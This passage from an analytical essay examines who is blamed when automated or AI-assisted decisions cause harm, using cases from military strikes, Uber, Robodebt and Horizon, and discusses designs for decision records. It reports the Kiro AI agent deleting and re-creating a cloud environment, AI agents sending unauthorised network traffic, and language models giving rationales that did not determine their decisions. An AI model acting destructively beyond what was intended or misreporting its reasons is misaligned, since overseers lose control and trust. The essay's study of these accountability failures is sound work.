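In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime (Reuters, carried by Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). The US had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site and had not verified it sufficiently. The mission considered this worse than negligence because the US had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".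 This reasoning applies whether or not AI was involved, since forces that know their information may be out of date have a duty to check it.

Military investigators had provisionally concluded by March that US forces were probably responsible for the school strike, but that does not identify which people were responsible. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school intentionally, which addresses intent but not recklessness. In July the administration had still neither accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings, according to South China Morning Post's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings be published. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, but The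 Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence. Neither the US nor Iran belongs to the ICC, so a trial there is unlikely.

Lawfare compares the Minab strike with US strikes on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which officials called a tragic incident, and on a family in Kabul in 2021, which they called a tragic mistake. Neither of these earlier strikes led to criminal charges against US personnel. AI did not create the difficulty of finding a responsible person. Patriot missile crews and the crew of the USS *Vincennes* also shot down aircraft by mistake while using much older automated systems.

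Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Such checks might well have identified the school, but a better procedure does not establish who knew about the weakness in the old one. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

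### What governments have agreed

In 2019, countries discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles stating that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles also call for a responsible chain of human command and control. They are not binding, and they do not specify what the humans in that chain must know or how long they need to think.

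The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not turn them into law. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that decisions required consensus and that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At 4:30 on the last morning, negotiators announced that countries would "elaborate" an instrument and that a group of experts would report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

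A treaty might not have covered Lavender or Maven anyway. The talks have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and a person formally decides when either of these systems is used. A 2023 US defence directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it also leaves out most software that only recommends targets, because it concerns weapon systems. A military could therefore keep a person in the process, give that person 20 seconds to decide, and avoid the rules on autonomous weapons. The older duties to verify targets and supervise subordinates would still apply.

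### The head of the benefits agency

The elements of command responsibility are a good guide to what a designer would have to build before it became fair to hold the head of a benefits agency accountable for a wrongful suspension. Few people would want to imprison the head for this, as they might for a war crime, but the head could be dismissed or questioned by a legislative committee, or a court could issue an order against the agency.

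The agency should name one superior who can actually stop the system. If that is the agency's head, they need the authority to switch off the recommendations, reduce the caseload, or require more than one click before a payment stops. If the vendor contract lets only the vendor change the settings or retrieve the logs, the head is in something like Bemba's position, dependent on outsiders to investigate. And if a minister imposed the quota of two hundred cases a day and refused every request to lower it, the minister controlled the caseload and should answer for it. A named superior who cannot stop the system may become a more senior moral crumple zone. The same is true of the named owners that some people propose for AI laboratories' decisions.

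The head also needs reporting channels that make problems hard to miss. Officers may have realised within a week that nobody could check the files, but that was of little use if the head never heard about it. The agency could send the head a monthly report showing how quickly officers accept recommendations, how often they reject them, and how many suspensions it later reverses. Officers should be able to add warnings without going through the manager whose quota they are criticising. The report should be short, even if that makes it incomplete, because the head is unlikely to notice a warning on page 140, yet the agency could still say it had told them. The agency should also adopt the stricter military standard and hold the head responsible for what they should have known. Otherwise the head could avoid responsibility by cancelling the report.

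Records should show what the head was told, when, and what they did next. Suppose the March report gave a median review time of six seconds, the head replied that the figures looked efficient, and the woman lost her payment in June. An investigator would have good evidence that the head knew about the risk and had three months to act. If the head had instead asked for more staff, been refused, and switched off one-click suspensions, the same records would protect them. The judges decided Bemba's appeal largely on whether he had taken measures of this kind, so superiors who take reasonable measures have good reason to record them.

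Finally, the head should have a duty to investigate that does not depend on public pressure. An inquiry should start automatically when a suspension puts someone in hospital or when reversals rise. People who did not choose the software or set the caseload should conduct it, and the agency should publish their findings with claimants' details removed. Amnesty International has asked investigators of the Minab strike to examine how AI may have been used at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. In the benefits agency, investigators would trace the case from the scanned form through the recommendation, the officer's screen and the quota to the head. They would also check the files of everyone else the system recorded as not returning a form, because some of those people may still be without their payments.

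## What do investigations of past failures show about where blame lands?

Several official investigations have tried to trace a failure from the person at the controls back to the people who chose, tested and ran the system. Most of the systems were not AI in today's sense, but in each case somebody had to answer for what a computer had shown them. The investigators recorded details that the short stories used in experiments leave out, such as what was on the screen, which safeguards managers had removed, and who had received a warning.

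### Patriot, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They got no reply to an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

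Nearly everything the Patriot crew could see supported the mistake. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the types Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The board of inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

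Accounts differ on how long the operators had. Cummings, citing a 2003 Army document, writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The two figures may measure different parts of the process, but neither source explains the difference. A minute might have been enough, because the board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

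US investigators found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After this, commanders ordered launchers onto standby so that somebody would take a second look before the system fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed on 2 April. By his account, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

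The official summary gives a different impression. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports it, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, each grew more confident because the others agreed, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, however, nobody decided to fire. To settle this, an investigator would need to know the director's exact words, which mode the batteries were in, and whether the director's screen displayed that mode.

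An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. US Central Command told the *Post* that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, paid more attention to how the Army had set up the system. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month when Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. Yet the Army ran Patriot largely automatically, a mode suited to heavy missile attacks. The electronic identification system had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

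Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. One of the Army's investigators later told him that his paper had "predicted everything that happened". It therefore seems fair that the crews were not punished, but the published summaries do not identify anyone senior who had to explain why those problems persisted.

### The *Vincennes* and its displays

US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system. The US Navy had a similar system, Aegis, but preferred to have several sailors identify each radar contact (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). Even so, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

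Captain Will Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than five minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a threat. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's sensors collected accurate data, but sailors told Rogers that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Cummings partly blames the display, which did not show how fast the altitude was changing. Sailors had to calculate this themselves by comparing readings taken at different times.

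*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history published by the Navy, describes another problem. Captain Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that 4474 was descending. This was true, but the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. Anyone reading a transcript would see a correct answer to Rogers's question and would need the history of the track numbers to discover the mistake.

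Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, recommended that the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He found no culpable conduct on board and argued that Iran bore the main responsibility, because it had started the gunboat battle and let an airliner fly into it. The Secretary of Defense ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, according to a US Department of Defense memorandum, and Rogers later received a medal.

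Cox reports that Rogers had taken his ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after gunfire near his helicopter. The first public version of the investigation left this out. Some other officers thought Rogers had created the emergency himself. A better display might have saved the airliner, but that criticism would still have applied.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, examined what the car and Vasquez each did.

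According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not correctly predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver, Vasquez, to do that. But *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that the car did not notify Vasquez when it detected Herzberg.

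Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had the authority to take over and could have seen the road.

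Uber, her employer, had made that lapse more likely and more dangerous. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had removed the second person from its test cars. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, yet Uber rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver. Those recordings were strong evidence against Vasquez after the crash, but managers could have used them earlier to see how well their drivers were paying attention.

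In March 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB adopted its report on the company's safety culture eight months later. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

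The NTSB lists Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failures as contributing factors, but it does not assign legal fault. US law also bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Holding Vasquez partly responsible seems fair, but it is harder to justify her being the only person to receive a criminal sentence.

### Robodebt

In Tempe, the person nearest the harm could still steer the car. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, removed most of the human checking from a decision that officials had previously made. From 2016, the government's welfare service compared the annual income people had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income they had declared while claiming benefits. If the figures did not match and the person could not prove what they had earned, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

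Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then stops working and claims benefits for the other six. Averaging this income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 per fortnight. The system would count A$500 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, even if the student had declared everything correctly. The student might need payslips from years earlier to disprove this.

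The Robodebt scheme raised roughly A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned the method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Australian social security law allows a decision by an approved computer program to count as a decision by the head of the department. Each such decision could therefore be attributed to a named person, but no department head could have considered all those cases. In many of them, no official had examined the debt before the letter went out.

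The Royal Commission could still establish a lot about what senior people knew, because emails, drafts and legal advice survived. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal ministers took to Cabinet left out the need to change the law. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and few other recipients could learn from decisions of this kind because the tribunal did not publish them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with the department's head the same year.

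In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct 97 times in total. It could not impose penalties on those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

### Horizon

Sub-postmasters run local post offices in the UK, mostly as independent contractors. From 1999 the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing from their branches. The Post Office accused many of them of theft or false accounting, and it could bring its own prosecutions.

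About 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Kahn and colleagues put the figure at 736, probably because some counts include only cases that the Post Office prosecuted itself. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the harm "disastrous". Some people went to prison, and the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

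Branch transactions were recorded under users' names and the sub-postmaster signed off the accounts, so on paper the sub-postmaster had done everything. In two judgments in 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that neither record was reliable evidence of what the sub-postmaster had done. Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall. To keep trading, sub-postmasters had to accept the system's figure and could then try to contest it through a telephone helpline. Some who signed accounts they believed to be wrong were later convicted of false accounting.

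Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the early version of Horizon, such a transaction could look as if someone in the branch had entered it. A username in a log identifies an account, which other people or the software itself may be able to use. In the invented benefits agency, if the vendor's support staff could enter "accept" under an officer's staff number, the log line would not even show who had clicked.

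The people accused could not check for this because Fujitsu held the detailed records and the Post Office controlled requests for them. Courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose known problems.

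Designers can draw several requirements from this. Support staff should never be able to act under a user's name, and the log should record their access. Users who disagree with a figure need a way to dispute it inside the system and still open the next day, without signing to say they accept it. Anyone accused on the basis of a log should be able to have an independent expert examine it and the system's error reports. Protecting the log from later alteration would not have been enough, because the system can create false entries in the first place.

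Kahn and colleagues treat Horizon as a case of automation bias. This probably fits the investigators and jurors who trusted the computer, but not people who had reason to know better. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that Williams was satisfied that senior and more junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The ICC's test for military commanders has almost the same wording.

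Nigel Railton, the current chair of the Post Office, apologised and said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. This is true, but it also describes the problem of many hands. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the rest of the inquiry's findings would not appear before September 2026, and that police were waiting for them before recommending any charges. By then, some sub-postmasters had lived with false convictions for more than twenty years.

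### Kiro and "user error"

AI agents can act first and leave people to argue afterwards about who allowed it. In mid-December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stopped working in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The *Financial Times*, as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

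Amazon denied that AI caused the interruption and attributed it to "user error", specifically access controls that someone had misconfigured. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also described the event as extremely limited and received no customer inquiries about it.

The two explanations are compatible, because a person can give an agent too much access and the agent can then use that access destructively. Amazon is right that an ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But someone has to write the deletion into a script, whereas an agent may delete the environment when the engineer didn't expect it to. "User error" also doesn't specify who made the error. The user could be the engineer who gave Kiro the task or the administrator who set the permissions, and a manager may have told both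 of them to work that way.

Amazon adds that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it differently, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. An investigator would therefore want to know whether someone had turned these requests off. If not, someone may have approved the deletion, and the investigator would want to know what that person saw in the request. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon never published its internal account of the incident and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, so outsiders cannot answer these questions.

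Amazon built the agent, employed the engineers and investigated the failure. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the configuration, just as Air Canada had a reason to distance itself from its chatbot. Amazon's explanation may still be true, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the engineers deserve the blame without seeing the permission settings and the approval history.

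### What would have changed the attribution?

The table shows who formally decided in each case, how long they had to decide, and what happened to the people involved. The last column gives the missing feature that would probably have done most to change who got the blame or to settle who deserved it.

| Case | Who formally decided | Time available | Consequences for individuals | Most important missing feature |
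|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | Battery crew | About a minute | None | Information from other units |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Tactical director | Ten seconds to veto, according to Cummings | Board recommended a reprimand; Central Command ruled out discipline | Record of the firing mode and what the director saw |
| *Vincennes* | Captain | Under five minutes | None; censure withdrawn | Clear information on altitude and track numbers |
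| Uber, Tempe | Safety driver | 5.6 seconds from detection | Driver received probation | Record of who accepted the risk of removing safeguards |
| Robodebt | Department head, in law | Often no individual review | Misconduct findings against 12 officials | Record of legal advice that decision makers could not omit |
| Horizon | Sub-postmaster, on paper | Not the main problem | About 1,000 wrongful convictions | Independent access to logs |
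| Kiro | Unclear | Unknown | Not public | Record of permissions and approvals |

The time available for a decision has a large effect on blame. Crowe excused Rogers mainly because Rogers had so little time, and few people would have accepted the same mistake after half an hour of calm analysis. More time might not have saved the Tornado, though, because the Army had trained the Patriot crew not to use the time they had.

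Authority mattered most for the sub-postmasters. If Horizon had let them dispute a shortfall and had suspended the debt until somebody investigated, their signatures would have been much weaker evidence of dishonesty. The Post Office would also have had a growing list of disputes that its managers could not easily explain away.

The Post Office, the Army and the government bodies that ran Robodebt all needed somebody with the power to stop the system and a duty to respond to warnings. In Robodebt, a clear screen and an hour for each case could have helped an official spot individual errors, but the main problem was that the method itself was unlawful, and senior people had been told so. The Post Office could have discovered that Horizon made mistakes without a redesigned screen, and the Army had Hawley's paper and the results of its own exercises.

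Records can still help in such cases, even if they don't prevent the harm. Holmes could criticise particular officials because she could compare the legal advice with what Cabinet later received. In Tempe, the best record was a video of the most junior person involved. An employer that films its drivers could also require managers who remove a safeguard to sign a short statement of the risks they considered and why they accepted them.

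The outcomes also depended on who was judging. Military investigators treated stress, training and poor equipment as reasons to excuse their own crews. Vasquez and the sub-postmasters were criminally prosecuted, and the failures of the organisations around them did much less to protect them. Seven well-known incidents are too few to establish a general rule, and the law gives soldiers who believe they are under attack more latitude than it gives a driver watching television. But the sub-postmasters had done nothing wrong, and they received by far the harshest treatment. Their cases differed from the others because the record implicated them and their accuser controlled access to the rest of the evidence.

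## What should the human decision maker have to write down?

If the benefits agency's log holds only the word "accept", an investigator cannot tell why the officer accepted. A recorded justification, which the officer writes and signs before the suspension takes effect, should supply the reason. Hospital doctors have long entered similar explanations in prescribing software when they override a warning about a drug. When researchers compared some of these explanations with what the doctors did next, the two often did not match.

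### Designing the record

The agency first has to choose when the officer writes. An officer who notes a provisional view before seeing the recommendation and then explains any change leaves evidence of how the recommendation affected the decision. If the officer writes only afterwards, a reader can't separate the officer's reasoning from the software's. But a request can come too early. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a warning about blood pressure that appeared as soon as a doctor opened a patient's chart. One doctor responded, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

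The officer could choose a reason from a menu or write one freely. A menu is quick and makes reasons easy to count, but it also lets someone who has no reason pick a plausible one. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders* describes a system that made doctors select a diagnosis for each antibiotic they prescribed. Their selections matched the diagnosis in the patient's chart 95.2 percent of the time, but this shows only that the two entries were consistent. A doctor who misdiagnosed a patient could have entered the same mistake twice. The menu's wording also matters. Selections matched the chart less often for bronchitis, possibly because the software added that antibiotics were "typically not indicated" for it, which gave doctors a reason to select something else.

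Who reads the reason may matter as much as its format. In an American trial, doctors who ordered an antibiotic for an infection it would not help had to type a justification, which other clinicians could see in the patient's record. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, if a doctor left the justification blank, the software entered "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Doctors who cancelled the order did not have to write a justification. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that this approach reduced inappropriate prescribing, which rose again after the trial's prompts and other measures ended.

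A similar requirement for opioid prescriptions had no clear effect. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, tested it in a trial across 48 practices. They left out the embarrassing sentence at the request of the committees in charge of the record systems. The adjusted odds of a prescription were 0.74 times as high with the requirement as without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because only about 3 percent of the patients received an opioid, when the researchers had planned for about 20 percent. The result therefore doesn't show that leaving out the sentence made the requirement ineffective.

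The officer should sign specific statements that somebody could check, such as which folders the officer searched. Signing "I have reviewed this case" records little more than a click would. The officer should sign through a personal login, and any later explanation should appear as a separate, dated entry.

### What doctors wrote when they overrode warnings

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined warnings about drugs that might interact dangerously. To override one, a prescriber had to choose a reason from a short menu. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 338 appropriate. In 121 of these, the prescriber had selected "will monitor as recommended", but patients' charts showed that they ordered the necessary test in time in only 43 (35.5 percent). In 35 overrides, the prescriber said they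 would adjust the dose, and in 21 of those they did.

These prescribers had the most overrides, so others may have followed through more often. Some may have meant to order the test and forgotten. The entry is good evidence that the prescriber knew monitoring was necessary, which would matter if the patient came to harm, but it is poor evidence that any monitoring took place.

A missing reason can mislead too. In 80 of the 496 overrides, the prescriber chose "other" and left the explanation blank, but the researchers found a likely reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them.

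The records were much worse in the two Saudi hospitals that Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) studied in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Doctors there overrode 4.2 million warnings in two and a half years. For 43.3 percent of the overrides, they selected "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the warning. For another 37.7 percent, they selected no reason. They typed their own text only 13,461 times, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

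Yet when two pharmacists assessed a sample of 307 overrides, they judged 244 appropriate. Many warnings were so minor that overriding them hardly needed explaining. Almost 80 percent of the warnings concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several by prescribing warfarin tablets of different strengths to make up one dose. A useless reason is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision, and an organisation that demands reasons too often will probably get useless ones.

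Making the field compulsory does not solve this. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues, 2022) reports that all 11,350 of the most serious warnings at a third Saudi hospital received a response, because the software did not let users continue without one. An agency could likewise report a 100% response rate to a legislature even if no officer had thought about any of the cases.

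A recorded override does not prove that someone ignored the advice. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override a warning and then stop one of the drugs or order a heart test. In the trial that Samal and colleagues analysed, doctors overrode 59.6 percent of the blood pressure warnings. But they ordered treatment in line with the recommendations for 49.9 percent of patients, compared with 34.6 percent among doctors who never saw the warnings. Some doctors had evidently overridden a warning and followed its advice later in another way.

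### When only disagreement needs a reason

Most of these systems require a reason only when the user departs from the advice. In the overloaded benefits office, a similar rule would make acceptance the quicker choice. An officer with two hundred cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If an override takes two minutes to explain, the officer has 24 seconds left to discover that the recommendation is wrong. Acceptance is already the safer choice for an officer who fears blame, and the rule would make it look even safer, because an override would leave a signed argument that a manager could later attack.

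How much a required reason affects people's choices depends on how much effort it takes to give one. The doctors studied by Samal and colleagues had to give a reason to override a warning but not to accept it, and most overrode it anyway, probably because choosing a reason from a menu takes only a few seconds. They could also postpone the warning without a reason, and did so 14.6 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that some did this to avoid giving a reason. Accepting without a reason also carried risks, because the software had already ticked the recommended orders. In four cases a doctor seems to have ordered a drug by mistake, and the patient noticed the error.

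Some evidence about decisions with more at stake comes from courts. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that bail decisions changed considerably at first, but that judges drifted back towards their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases, and suggested that it protected them from blame if the defendant committed another crime. So having to give a reason did not stop judges from departing from the recommendation, but the recommendation may still have made following it feel safer.

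Caseworkers in Poland overrode their software much less often. From 2014, job centres used it to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that staff changed fewer than one in a hundred classifications, with lack of time and fear of supervisors among the explanations. Judges have far more independence than job centre staff, so comparing the two examples doesn't isolate the effect of having to write a reason.

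The antibiotic trial suggests a better rule for the benefits agency. The trial required extra work for an action that was usually wrong, and none for the safer choice. The agency could likewise require a reason for every suspension, whether or not the software recommended it, and none for letting a payment continue. An officer who disagreed with a recommendation to suspend would then have less to write than one who agreed. The trial protocol *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* similarly requires doctors to justify certain risky opioid prescriptions, but only for patients who a model predicts are at elevated risk of an overdose.

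This rule would also lose the agency money, because some officers would let doubtful payments continue to avoid the writing. The agency could limit the loss by reviewing a random sample of continued payments. A wrongly continued payment is usually easier to put right than a hospital stay, so it seems better to err towards continuing payments.

### Reasons that fit the decision too well

People can decide first and look for reasons later. Having the officer write down a reason before the decision takes effect reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the officer may have made up their mind on seeing the recommendation. In that case, the written reason is unreliable evidence of what caused the decision. It can still show what the officer claimed to know at the time, and it prevents the officer from substituting a better argument after the woman is in hospital.

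Standard phrases are harder to interpret. If an officer wrote "no form on file" in sixty cases, all sixty forms may have been missing, so a reader would have to check the files. If several files contained the form, that would be evidence that the officer did not look, and the agency could have found this out well before anyone appealed. A reason that names a document or gives a date for a promised action is more useful than a general one because somebody can check it.

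People who expect blame may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare this to a surgeon who keeps their death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose a form of process accountability, in which reviewers ask whether the decision maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would then be "defended by its record". They admit that this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

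### A named person and a recorded challenge

The main proposal is that companies building the most advanced AI keep a record of every consequential decision. The record would name the person who made the decision, the people who provided the evidence, and anyone who objected in advance. It would also include the objection itself, whether the decision was still reversible, and how things turned out. Companies would record the decision to release a model and also earlier choices, such as which safety tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

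A recorded challenge is the most useful addition to an ordinary justification, because a decision maker who writes alone can leave out the best argument against the decision. Under the proposal, the challenge comes from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead, and the record shows whether the decision maker accepted, overrode or ignored it. An independent supervisor would see the challenger's name but the public would not, so that junior staff could object without being punished. If a disaster followed, investigators would know who had read which warning and proceeded. If someone added the challenge only after the decision, the record would suggest a debate that could not have changed the outcome.

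The decision maker should record whether the decision can be reversed, because that determines how much checking to do first. A laboratory can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An objection to publishing the weights is therefore useful only if someone raises it before the release.

The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of review. Better forms also would not help when people don't realise they are making a decision. The paper describes how engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. If the engineers did not recognise the traffic as a warning, they may not have thought they were deciding anything, and so would have had nothing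 to record. And a named person without the power to delay a release would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for something they could not control. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this by requiring someone senior, with defined authority, and by keeping the wider chain of evidence and challenge on the record.

### When the AI writes the reasons

An officer could ask a chatbot to write the justification and then sign it. An entry like "Gjgfh" is obviously empty, but a fluent paragraph that cites the claimant's file looks like careful thought. The signature would show only that the officer adopted the text, not that the officer had read it or that the reasons were the officer's own.

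The reasons an AI gives for a decision might not be its real ones. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested this with software that decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a language model rejected a patient, the researchers changed the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then asked the model again. If those reasons had determined the decision, the model should now have accepted the patient. The best of the ordinary systems did so in 65.0 percent of cases, and the worst in 26.6 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because the models were not the newest and a clinician who checked some of the altered records found only about 80 percent of them valid. But a person who signs such an explanation may be vouching for a reason that had no effect on the decision.

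In the paper's own system, VERDICT, a language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into separate conditions, and labels each as observed in the record, filled in by a policy on missing information, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision and finds the smallest change that would reverse it. Making that change always reverses the decision within the translated version of the case.

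In the benefits case, such a system could reveal that "she did not return the form" was an assumption. The record would show that the software had found no form under the right label, and that agency policy treated this as a failure to return it. An officer could then check the rest of the file for the form. But the language model can still mistranslate a rule or miss a document, and the solver will then draw valid conclusions from a false premise.

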